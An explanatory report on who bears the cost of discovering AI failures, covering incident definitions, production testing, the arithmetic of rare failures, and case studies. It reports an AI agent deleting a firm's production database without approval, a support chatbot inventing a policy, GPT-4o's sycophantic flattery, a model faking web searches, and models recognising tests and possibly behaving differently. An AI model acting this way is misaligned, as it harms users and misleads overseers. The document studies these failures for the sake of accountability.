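# Who bears the cost of discovering AI failures: user reports, incident databases and testing in production

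## What counts as an AI failure, an incident and a test in production

Developers test AI systems before release, but the tests miss some faults. People encounter these faults while using a product or when someone else's system makes a decision about them, and the developer may learn of the problem only when one of them complains. Several organisations now collect such events in public databases, and laws in the European Union and California require some developers to report the most serious ones. By the time a failure is discovered this way, someone has usually suffered some loss. A few terms need to be defined before asking who bears these losses.

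In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding assistant made by Anysphere, found that the program logged them out when they switched devices. When they wrote to customer support, an emailed reply signed "Sam" said the logouts were "expected behavior" under a new login policy (Goldman, 2025, *A customer support AI went rogue*). Anysphere had no such policy, and Sam was a chatbot. The story spread through programmers' forums, and customers reportedly cancelled subscriptions over it (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1039*). Michael Truell, a co-founder, then wrote on Reddit that the bot had given a wrong answer. According to the technology news site eWeek, he later attributed the logouts to a security update. An ordinary software fault had therefore caused the logouts, and the AI system added a false explanation through the same channel that users would normally use to report a fault.

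### Failures and flaws

An AI failure is an AI system behaving in a way its developer did not intend or should not have allowed, whether or not anyone is harmed. The definition includes "should not have allowed" because intention is a poor guide by itself. With conventional software, a tester can usually check the output against a specification. In machine learning, as Felderer and Ramler (2021) point out in *Quality Assurance for AI-based Systems*, the learning algorithm extracts rules from data, nobody has written the rules down beforehand, and the tester often lacks a correct answer to compare with the output. Developers also accept a certain rate of error. In Felderer and Ramler's example, a system with 99% accuracy will fail in about one run out of a hundred. Each of those errors is a failure, even though the developer expected errors of that kind and released the system anyway.

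A flaw is a lasting property of a system that makes failures possible. The email about the login policy was a failure, caused by the bot's tendency to make up a policy when it had no answer. That tendency was the flaw, and it would have remained after any single answer was corrected. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common reporting form, uses "flaw" for its broadest category, which covers any conditions or behaviours that let a system violate a written or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. Under either definition, somebody can report a flaw before it has hurt anyone.

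*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) traces how a flaw leads to an incident through a chain of causes. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a browser or a command line.) The most distant causes are system factors, such as the training data or the developer's standing instructions, which stay the same from one use to the next and can produce whole classes of incidents. Contextual factors, such as a tool with wider permissions than the task needs, are closer to the incident. The most immediate cause is the agent's own error in reading a situation or choosing what to do. Repairing the damage from one incident doesn't remove the causes earlier in the chain.

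### Incidents and hazards

For incidents and hazards there are official definitions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, published its own in 2024 after more than 18 months of deliberation, as the OECD's *Name it to tame it* recounts. In the full text, Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, call an AI incident an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm of one of these kinds:

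- injury or harm to people's health, which includes mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment, where "property" takes in financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation.

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" an incident. Near misses, where harm could have followed but did not, therefore count as hazards.

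*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares definitions of an incident and finds that the EU's AI Act, like the OECD, limits "serious incident" to harm that has happened, while the AI Incident Database also includes near harm. California's law on the most advanced models covers one kind of event even when nobody is hurt, namely a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls. The same event can therefore be an incident under one scheme and a hazard, or not covered at all, under another. The paper leaves open whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. The AI Incident Database gave the Cursor affair a single entry, although the bot may have sent its invented policy to many customers.

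Suppose a chatbot states the wrong dose of a common drug, but the reader is a pharmacist and ignores it. This is a failure, and it is also a hazard because the next reader may not be a pharmacist, but it is not an incident. A real case is harder to classify. *Chatbot-ul unei bănci din România a jignit un client*, from the Romanian news outlet Gândul, reports that a customer of Libra Internet Bank complained to the bank's virtual assistant that he was wasting his time. The assistant called him an idiot and offered to pass him to a human colleague. He laughed and published the conversation, and the bank apologised and added safeguards. Only the bank seems to have been harmed. Perset and Aranda count an organisation's reputation as property, so a literal reader could call this an incident with the deployer as its victim.

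A hiring filter might mark down applicants from one ethnic group, in breach of employment law, without anyone noticing. Under the OECD's definition, the incident dates from the first unlawful rejection, because the definition requires harm but does not require anyone to know about it. Such a filter can run for years with no entry in any database. Sidhu and colleagues observe that developers and deployers may be unable to detect incidents whose effects are spread thinly over many people, so detection depends entirely on reports from those affected. But a rejected applicant sees only their own rejection, which looks like any other.

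A deepfake scam raises the opposite difficulty. When a criminal clones a voice with a commercial tool and tricks a man out of his savings, the tool has worked as designed. The scam is still an incident, because Perset and Aranda include intentional misuse under "use" and financial loss under harm to property. Whether it is also a failure depends on what the developer should have allowed. A tool with no check for the speaker's consent is easier to fault than one whose checks the criminal defeated with forged papers. Incidents and failures therefore overlap, but neither category contains the other.

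### From a failure to someone who can fix it

An AI failure comes to light in at least four steps: the failure occurs, someone notices that something is wrong, someone attributes the problem to the AI system, and someone who can repair it hears about it.

These need not happen in order, as the Cursor case shows. The customers who received Sam's email believed the policy was real and were angry about it. Their complaints reached Truell, who could act on them, and according to press accounts he was the one who identified the email as a chatbot's mistake. If the bot had invented a rule that annoyed nobody, the company might never have learned of it. In the hiring filter case, the sequence stops at the start. It can also stall near the end, after the right party has heard about the failure. In early 2026 a bug caused Microsoft's Copilot Chat to summarise emails labelled confidential. Neowin's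 *Microsoft is uploading your confidential emails to Copilot for summarization* dates the first report of the bug to 21 January and suggests that Microsoft hurried the fix only after the press covered it in February. This is an inference from the timing, and Microsoft's statement neither confirms nor denies it.

### The path to release

A new model or update usually goes through several stages before it reaches everyone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the stages for ChatGPT in roughly the order below, though other developers vary the order.

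| Stage | What the developer does | Who meets the system |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluation | Runs the model on prepared inputs and scores the outputs | Staff |
| Expert testing and red teaming | Has specialists use the model by hand, and has others attack it on purpose | Staff and invited outsiders |
| A/B test | Gives randomly chosen users different versions and compares the results | A small number of users |
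| Staged rollout | Releases the change to a small share of users and widens the share if nothing goes wrong | A growing share of users, and the people their use affects |
| General release | Makes the system available to all | All users, and the people their use affects |
| Monitoring | Watches live use, and may withdraw the change | As at general release |

Not every early-stage test can stop a launch. As of its 2025 account, OpenAI used its evaluations of hallucination (stating false things as fact) and deception more to track progress than to block releases, and it committed to changing that. Monitoring is mostly automatic. As Sidhu and colleagues describe it, fast filters screen inputs and outputs, slower filters re-examine what those flag, and periodic log reviews look for patterns that both missed.

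The A/B test is normally the first stage that puts members of the public at risk. If a system gives one bad answer in every hundred, a thousand prepared prompts will produce about ten bad answers, which only the developer sees. If 1% of a million users then ask the system one question each, about 100 people will get a bad answer. At general release, about 10,000 will. The failure rate stays the same, but exposure grows. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines exposure as the opportunity for harm to occur. A staged rollout limits how many people encounter a failure, provided that somebody notices and stops it in time.

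This line has exceptions. Perset and Aranda note that training a model on proprietary material can infringe copyright, in which case the harm occurs before every test in the table. A driverless car on trial exposes pedestrians to risk before the product has any customers. In the other direction, OpenAI said in 2025 that it planned an "alpha" phase for some updates, in which volunteers would try a model before other users.

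Production testing means learning how a system behaves by running it on real users or in public settings. It includes deliberate tests, such as A/B tests, but a general release also becomes a production test in effect when the developer relies on complaints and logs to find what earlier stages missed. There are good reasons to do some production testing. Felderer and Ramler explain that offline tests depend on historical data, which does not fully represent future data, and cannot show how users react. They also remark that "testing in production" can look like an oxymoron for safety-critical systems, such as those that control vehicles, because a developer ought to remove dangerous defects beforehand or have a clear way of handling them. Whether production testing is also an experiment on people in the research-ethics sense is a separate question.

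### Kinds of cost and the parties who bear them

The cost of discovery is the harm done, and the labour and money spent, from when a failure first occurs until the developer learns of it and acts. The cost can keep growing after the developer knows about the failure. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), a machine-written summary in the organisation's incident monitor, reports that several programmers lost files and whole databases to the model even though OpenAI had warned of such risks.

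Injury is the most serious harm. Mengesha and colleagues cite press reports from 2024 to 2026 of suicides, often of teenagers, among people who had confided in chatbots, and lawsuits alleging that the chatbots lacked adequate safeguards. Lost time is a much less serious harm but probably a far more common one. Melanie Warrick, a Cursor customer who spoke to Goldman, got the same canned reply from support several times about an error that never cleared, and gave up on the product. Reporting flaws also takes time. Longpre and colleagues note that a person who finds a flaw common to several companies' models has to notify each company separately. Lost trust is harder to measure, though cancelled subscriptions give some idea of it.

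In privacy cases, the parties may disagree about whether there was any loss. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026) refers to privacy breaches. Microsoft replied, in a statement printed by Neowin, that the bug gave nobody access to information they were not already authorised to see. Both may be right, since an organisation that had configured Copilot to exclude certain emails lost a protection it relied on, even if no unauthorised person read them.

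Four parties can bear these costs: the developer, who builds the system; the deployer, who uses it in a product or service; the user, who operates it; and the third party, who doesn't operate it but is affected by it. One company may fill two of these roles, as Anysphere did when it used a chatbot to answer its customers' emails.

Real cases may involve more parties than that. In April 2026 a Cursor agent running on a model from the AI company Anthropic deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car-rental companies. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that the deletion took about nine seconds and that no human had approved it. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) gives the founder's account that the agent hit a credential problem during a routine task and tried to fix it by deleting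 a storage volume. PocketOS was the user. Its rental clients were third parties, and three months of reservations were temporarily lost. Railway, which hosted the data, neither developed nor deployed the agent, but its systems contributed to the failure. In the terms of Ezell and colleagues, the contextual factors were an access token with full permissions and an old Railway interface that deleted data immediately. The agent's own error was to guess that the deletion would affect only test data, though the evidence for this is the agent's explanation after the fact, which is weak evidence of why it acted. Railway has since added a delay to deletions through that interface, but this does not make agents less likely to guess.

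The disruption lasted about 30 hours. Railway's chief executive told Leib that his team restored the data 30 minutes after he and the founder got in touch, so by his account most of the disruption came before they spoke.

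## Why users often find failures before developers do

### The arithmetic of rare failures

A developer who runs 10,000 test conversations with a chatbot can easily miss a failure that will happen every day after release. Suppose the failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations on average, and the test conversations are a random sample of those that real users will have. Each test conversation then has a 0.99999 chance of avoiding the failure, so the chance that all 10,000 avoid it is 0.99999 to the power of 10,000, or about 90%.

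If a failure occurs in each conversation with probability p, the chance that it never appears in n independent conversations is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. To have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, a developer needs roughly 3/p conversations. For a failure that occurs in 1 in 100,000 conversations, that is about 300,000 conversations. A service with 10 million conversations a day would produce about 100 such failures daily.

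| How often the failure occurs | Chance that 10,000 test conversations miss it | Conversations needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Cases per day at 10 million conversations a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | under 0.01% | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 300,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.9% | 30 million | 1 |

Some failures are rare enough that a test of thousands of replies can miss them. The OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from users who let the company use their data to improve its models. For the GPT-5.4 Thinking model, automated graders found disallowed sexual content in about 110 of every 100,000 live replies, disallowed content about extremism in 4.6 and disallowed content about self-harm in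 3.7. At that last rate, a random sample of 10,000 replies would have about a 69% chance of containing no disallowed self-harm content.

Even when a case turns up, a reviewer has to recognise it. Williams and colleagues looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 live replies, and assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times. On that assumption, they could rule out new kinds that occur at least once in 35,000 replies. A kind slightly rarer than that would still occur about 280 times a day in a service that gives 10 million replies a day.

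Developers can improve these odds by choosing prompts that are likely to provoke a failure, instead of sampling at random. They can also forecast failures that are too rare to appear in testing. A model may answer safely throughout a small beta test and then reveal dangerous information somewhere among billions of requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each test query will produce a particular bad behaviour, which can be above zero even when every sampled answer is safe. The largest of these probabilities rise predictably as the number of queries grows, so a developer can extend the trend to volumes up to a thousand times larger than the test. However, somebody has to specify the behaviour first, and nobody had thought to specify many of the failures that reach the public.

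### What a larger test would still miss

The calculation above also depends on test conversations resembling real ones, and Williams and colleagues explain why they often don't. Test suites tend to be narrow, and testers distort the sample by writing or selecting prompts for their difficulty. Models can also often recognise when they are being tested, and may then behave differently. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 guess the source of transcripts, it classed at least 98.9% of those from each group of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. This result shows that the tests are recognisable, but it doesn't measure how much the model's behaviour changed as a result.

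People also use products in ways the developer didn't plan for. In May 2025 OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. Even a large test suite written for earlier uses would contain few such conversations.

In long conversations, a failure can depend on something many messages earlier, or build up so gradually that no single reply looks bad. A test that scores one reply at a time will miss it. Agents that work for hours present the same difficulty. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave a small internal group access to a model trained for long-running tasks. While using it, the group ran into novel failures that the company's existing pre-release evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures,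 and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

Developers may miss a failure because they measure the wrong thing. An A/B test that records approval and return visits shows whether people like a version, but people can like a version that is bad for them. Staff who use the product all day may also miss a bug because their build differs from the public one and has other experiments switched on. OpenAI and Anthropic have each described a case like this in detail.

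Testing on real conversations is a promising remedy. Williams and colleagues take people's conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, have the unreleased model write the next reply, and audit the results. For kinds of disallowed content whose rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

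The researchers also tried the method on a failure that had already reached the public. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. OpenAI later found that an audit of simulated conversations would have exposed this before release. For GPT-5.4, the same method predicted 1.7 cases of this behaviour per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. The researchers attributed errors of this size mainly to differences between the simulated and live environments. The method makes developers less dependent on users' complaints, but it starts from users' conversations with the previous model, so it can't include uses that people take up only when the new model arrives.

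### ChatGPT's sycophantic update, April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI, it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of memory, fresher data and user feedback. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One change rewarded the model during training for replies that got a thumbs-up, which users tend to give to agreeable replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

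When the combined model was reviewed, the offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discourage it and the company had researchers working on the related problems of mirroring and emotional reliance. OpenAI therefore had only the testers' impressions to weigh against the good results, and it launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

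The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were then using ChatGPT each week, so even a few days exposed a very large number of people to the update.

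Accounts differ on how much OpenAI knew before the release. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found this version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. According to the article, management approved it anyway because people in the A/B test came back more often. On either account, somebody inside OpenAI noticed a problem before the general public did, but the testers' concerns carried less weight than the public's later complaints.

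The people in the A/B test were the first outside the company to use the sycophantic model, and their behaviour counted in its favour. Users are bad at noticing a failure that pleases them. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) describes a more worrying sign in March, when Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The senders wanted to share a wonderful experience, not report a fault. Their emails came before the April update, but The Decoder notes that the March version, which OpenAI later restored, also had sycophancy problems.

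### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for programmers, which reads, writes and runs code. In March and April 2026, many users complained that it had become worse. On 23 April, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three separate changes.

| Change | In effect | What testing had shown | What users noticed |
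|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks | The tool seemed less intelligent |
| Old reasoning cleared from sessions left idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | No fault in human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification or use by staff | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
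| New instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and usually at most 100 in a final answer | 16 April to 20 April | No drop in the chosen evaluations over several weeks | Poorer code |

Anthropic deliberately lowered the default reasoning effort, which sets how long the model thinks before it acts, because at the high setting the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. The company announced the change inside the product and later added notices telling people how to reverse it, but most kept the new default. After more complaints, Anthropic restored the old setting and called the change the wrong trade-off. Its tests had correctly measured the loss of intelligence, but they could not show that customers would rather wait longer than accept that loss.

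The change to idle sessions contained a bug. The program normally keeps Claude's reasoning in the conversation, so that at each later step the model has a record of why it made its earlier edits. Anthropic wanted to delete old reasoning once, when somebody returned to a session after more than an hour, to make resuming cheaper. Instead, the program deleted it at every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its choices. The deletions also prevented the system from reusing stored text, which Anthropic believes is why some customers reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

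To see the bug, a tester would have had to leave a session alone for an hour and then continue it for several turns. Even then, Anthropic's staff might have missed it, because an internal experiment with message queues made the problem harder to reproduce, and a separate change to the display of reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested external builds. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It later had two of its own models review the faulty code along with the related code. Opus 4.7 found the bug and the older Opus 4.6 did not, so better automated review might catch some faults of this kind before release.

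Anthropic detected the damage from the word limits only when it ran a broader set of evaluations during the investigation, removing lines from the instructions one at a time. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the limits.

Anthropic says it began investigating in early March but at first had trouble distinguishing the reports from normal variation in user feedback. The changes affected different groups of users on different dates, so the complaints did not point to one cause. Neither the company's evaluations nor its own use of the product initially reproduced the problems.

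Some customers gathered their own evidence. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, complained on the code-sharing site GitHub after an analysis of more than 6,800 coding sessions. According to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*, the logs showed that Claude had begun to give up early, dodge responsibility or ask for unnecessary permission about ten times a day, up from zero in early March. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic executives first responded to complaints by pointing to deliberate changes listed in the public record of updates, and that some customers felt the company was blaming them. Nolan also reports that Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, told Forbes that his team had measured a 47% fall in the quality of Claude's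 code. When Anthropic's report came out, Kennedy said he was glad of the effort but complained that it had taken a month.

Anthropic said that the people who had used the program's feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples online had "ultimately allowed us to identify and fix these problems". On 23 April it reset usage limits for all subscribers. It also promised to have more staff use the exact public build, run broader evaluations on every change to the standing instructions, and gradually release any change that might reduce intelligence.

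### When complaints look like noise

Anthropic had a similar problem seven months earlier. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that worsened Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. One bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests when it began on 5 August, and 16% in the worst hour after a routine load-balancing change on 29 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

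Then, too, the first complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation, and Anthropic did not investigate until late August, when they had become more frequent. Its evaluations missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also slowed the search by limiting when engineers could read conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous checks on its live systems. The 2026 faults were in the Claude Code product rather than the systems that run the models, so these checks might not have exposed them. But the company was again slow to learn from complaints that turned out to be right.

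Developers have some reason to be cautious about such complaints. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. They kept only pairs of models that had not changed since release. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of votes that called both answers bad rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that visitors judged often in both years, that share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote. Yet in 2024 the stronger model in a pair kept winning equally often. People apparently came to expect more as other models improved.

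A steady rise in complaints is therefore weak evidence that a product has changed. Laurenzo dates Claude's decline from February in PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*, but the earliest change in Anthropic's report took effect on 4 March. Rising expectations could explain the gap, as could a cause that Anthropic did not find. Her log counts are better evidence than her impression, because a count of how often a program gives up does not depend on her patience. A sudden jump in complaints is also harder to explain by gradually rising expectations. Negative reports spiked on 29 August 2025, the day of the traffic change, and Anthropic admits that it didn't immediately connect the two.

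### How often users come first

Developers choose which failures to write about at length, and they may choose the ones that users have already made public. Measuring how often users find failures first would require a large set of failures with a record of who detected each. The closest thing to that is a study of Microsoft's internal records.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, collected hundreds of thousands of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services between June 2020 and February 2024. "Incident" here has its engineering sense of a disruption to a service, whether or not anyone came to harm. Humans reported 38.3% of these incidents and automated monitors the rest. In Microsoft's other cloud services, humans reported 13.7%. Engineers needed 1.12 time units on average to contain a generative AI incident,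 against 0.65 for other incidents. (Microsoft does not disclose the length of a unit.)

The researchers attribute the higher share of incidents detected by humans to immature monitoring. Many monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service, and they raised false alarms in 11.0% of cases, compared with 3.8% elsewhere. Human reports also seem to slow the response somewhat. Engineers had to reassign 14.3% of human-detected generative AI incidents to another team, compared with about 9% of those detected by monitors. But generative AI incidents took longer to contain even when a monitor had detected them, so the source of the report explains only part of the delay.

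The 38.3% figure for "humans" includes both Microsoft's engineers and its customers, so it does not give the share for users alone. Also, 45.9% of the services were still in development or preview, when monitoring is likely to be thinner and more of the users may be staff or early testers.

Many of the incidents were also outages rather than cases of an AI system behaving wrongly. In a smaller set of severe incidents, the researchers classed 49.8% as degraded performance, 35.7% as failed deployments and only 14.5% as invalid outputs, such as poor answers or a broken content filter. A monitor can easily detect a server that has stopped responding, but a fluent wrong answer produces no error message. Chen and colleagues remark that users often identify and report invalid outputs, which fits the idea that users find this kind of failure first, but they give no count.

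*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), a newer study from the same company, examined 156 severe incidents from April to June 2025 on a Microsoft platform that runs AI models. Automatic alerts fired before any customer report in 115 of them, or about 74%. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 61.7%, because the newer study covers one platform and only severe incidents. Most of the incidents again involved capacity problems and crashes. About 60% came from the software that runs the models, typically because it timed out or ran out of resources, while invalid outputs made up about 3%. This suggests that monitors usually detect outages before customers report them, at least at a company with Microsoft's resources.

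*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) examines the failures that monitors miss more directly. Bajaj classified public cases from court documents, regulatory filings and companies' own accounts, and judged 53% of the 36 verifiable ones to be "silent", meaning that they were discovered only through an audit, a user's complaint or a manual review, weeks or months later. Because this category combines failures found by companies' own auditors with those found by users, it doesn't show what share users found. The sample is also small, and cases that end in court are more likely than most to have gone unnoticed for a long time. Bajaj also uses a broad definition of AI failure, since one of her leading examples is Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, which dates from 1999.

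### What the public counts leave out

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies the reports in the AI Incident Database, gives a much more lopsided figure. It labels only 2% of incidents as pre-deployment and almost all the others as post-deployment. A reader might conclude that the public, rather than testing, finds almost all failures.

According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), the post-deployment label describes the stage of a system's life from which the harm stems, and a language model assigns it after reading the reports. The label does not record who found the failure, so a harmful fault that a developer's own monitoring detects an hour after release still counts as post-deployment.

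Many of the entries also do not record the discovery of a failure in the ordinary sense. The MIT AI Risk Repository tags 51% of the incidents as intentional, and the most common purpose of the systems involved is making deepfake videos. Someone who uses such a tool for fraud already knows what it does. The category for AI safety problems, failures and limitations contains 22% of incidents, and even for these the timing label would not show whether a user, a journalist or an engineer noticed the problem first.

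The definition of an incident has a larger effect than either of these. Mengesha and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database's definition includes near harm. Even so, a failure that a tester finds and repairs before release will almost never become an entry, because it rarely harms anyone or comes close to doing so, and no journalist writes about it. Pre-deployment incidents would therefore make up a tiny share of entries even if developers caught nearly every failure in testing.

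Any count of AI failures made from public cases overstates the share that users find, because it leaves out the failures developers fixed before release. Suppose an AI system has 1,000 distinct failures, and the developer finds and fixes 900 of them before release. Of the remaining 100, users are the first to notice 60, and the developer's monitors detect the other 40. Users found 6% of all the failures, but someone who could see only the ones that reached the public would conclude that users found 60%. The size of this bias is unknown because developers rarely publish what they fixed before release, although OpenAI has published some cases of its agents misbehaving.

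Microsoft's internal records are less affected by the bias because they include faults that customers never heard of, but they too start only once a service is running, and they omit failures that nobody noticed. Automated review may find some of these. On its alignment research blog, OpenAI describes using AI models to review conversations in which the user's mood had worsened. These were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of its guidelines for model behaviour. Users had explicitly described some of the problems, but seemed unable to perceive others. Because users can't report failures they can't perceive, their share of discoveries may fall as more developers adopt such reviews, even if the number of complaints does not.

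The claim that users find most AI failures is therefore unproven, and it is probably false for AI failures as a whole, given how many faults ordinary testing must remove before release. The Microsoft studies suggest that it is false for outages and slow service. It is more plausible for bad outputs and bad behaviour in released products, where monitors have no error message to detect. Anthropic's two reports and OpenAI's account all describe failures of this kind, and in each case user complaints did much to get the problem fixed. But three cases that companies chose to describe cannot show that users find most such failures, and even in these cases users did not find everything themselves. OpenAI's testers had felt that something was off before the launch, and Anthropic's engineers worked out the cause of the trouble that users had noticed.

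## The work of noticing, proving and reporting a failure

Turning a bad experience with an AI system into a report a developer can use takes work. The user has to notice that something is wrong, rule out their own settings or wording as the cause, collect evidence that will persuade a stranger, and find somewhere to send it. The AMD director who complained about Claude Code in 2026 had thousands of session logs and the skill to analyse them, but few users have either. Since about 2020, researchers have been studying how ordinary people do this work, usually without pay, and where their efforts fail.

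### Testing a system together

*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term in its title to describe how users detect, examine and make sense of an algorithm's harmful behaviour while using it. The researchers collected 15 cases and studied four closely. In their account, an everyday audit begins when someone comes across a problem, usually by accident. That person tells others, the group proposes explanations and tests them, and ideally the operator then fixes the system. Cases can skip phases or return to earlier ones.

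One of the four cases began in September 2020, when Colin Madland, a PhD student, posted on Twitter (now X) that the video-calling program Zoom had failed to recognise a Black colleague's face. Twitter used a neural network to crop wide pictures to the part people were most likely to look at. Its preview of his screenshot of the two men showed only Madland, who has lighter skin. He flipped the picture so that the men changed sides, and the preview still showed only him.

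Another user put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. Someone suggested that the algorithm might prefer McConnell's red tie to Obama's blue one, but a further test with the ties swapped still showed McConnell. People also varied the background and contrast, and tried cartoon characters and dogs.

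These were sound small experiments because each changed one thing and kept the rest the same. They could not show how often the algorithm favoured lighter faces overall, since people tend to post striking results and ignore dull ones. Twitter said it had tested the system for bias before using it. It still apologised, and it had removed the algorithm by May 2021, according to *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (Li, Kingsley and colleagues, 2023). Twitter's researchers later measured how unequally the model treated racial and gender groups.

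Twitter could have started investigating much sooner. In January 2019, a user pointed out that the same algorithm had cropped the heads of two women, but not those of two men, out of a picture posted by the news site VentureBeat. Few other users joined in, little came of it, and the algorithm stayed in use for another 20 months before a complaint about it attracted wide attention. Shen and colleagues note that the people who started the two audits had similarly large followings. They suggest that the Black Lives Matter movement made users more alert to racial bias in 2020, but they leave open why only the second audit spread.

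Strong evidence does not guarantee attention. Guests on the travel site Booking.com found that a review with the lowest mark in every category still produced a score of 2.5 out of 10. Anyone could verify this, but reviewers could not talk to one another on the site, and their finding got little publicity. Small businesses on the review site Yelp suspected that it hid good reviews of firms that refused to buy advertising. They never proved it, and their lawsuits failed, but they had a discussion forum and their livelihoods were at stake, and their complaint became widely known. Booking.com eventually lowered its minimum score to 1, probably as an indirect result of the complaints about its scoring.

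The researchers found their 15 cases partly by searching the news, so attempts that nobody noticed are probably missing. The term "everyday user" also covers some unusual people. Joy Buolamwini, for example, was a researcher when she discovered that face-analysis software did not detect her face, and she went on to test several commercial products formally. Someone without her training could have had the same experience but been unable to prove it was part of a pattern.

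### Who does the work

Li and colleagues analysed 17,984 tweets from four audits to see who contributed what. Besides the Twitter case, the audits concerned ImageNet Roulette, an art project that showed people the often offensive labels an image classifier gave their photographs; Portrait AI, an app that redrew photographs as old paintings and often made people of colour look white; and the Apple Card, a credit card that reportedly gave some husbands much higher limits than their wives. They sorted 1,800 tweets by hand and trained a classifier with 88% accuracy to sort the rest.

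| What the tweet did | Twitter cropping | ImageNet Roulette | Portrait AI | Apple Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed an explanation or a test | 5.7% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Supplied evidence | 9.7% | 52.4% | 72.5% | 3.7% |
| Spread information about the case | 4.7% | 30.6% | 17.6% | 85.1% |
| Added social or technical context | 8.1% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 10.6% |
| Reacted emotionally | 69.2% | 13.3% | 8.1% | 0.3% |

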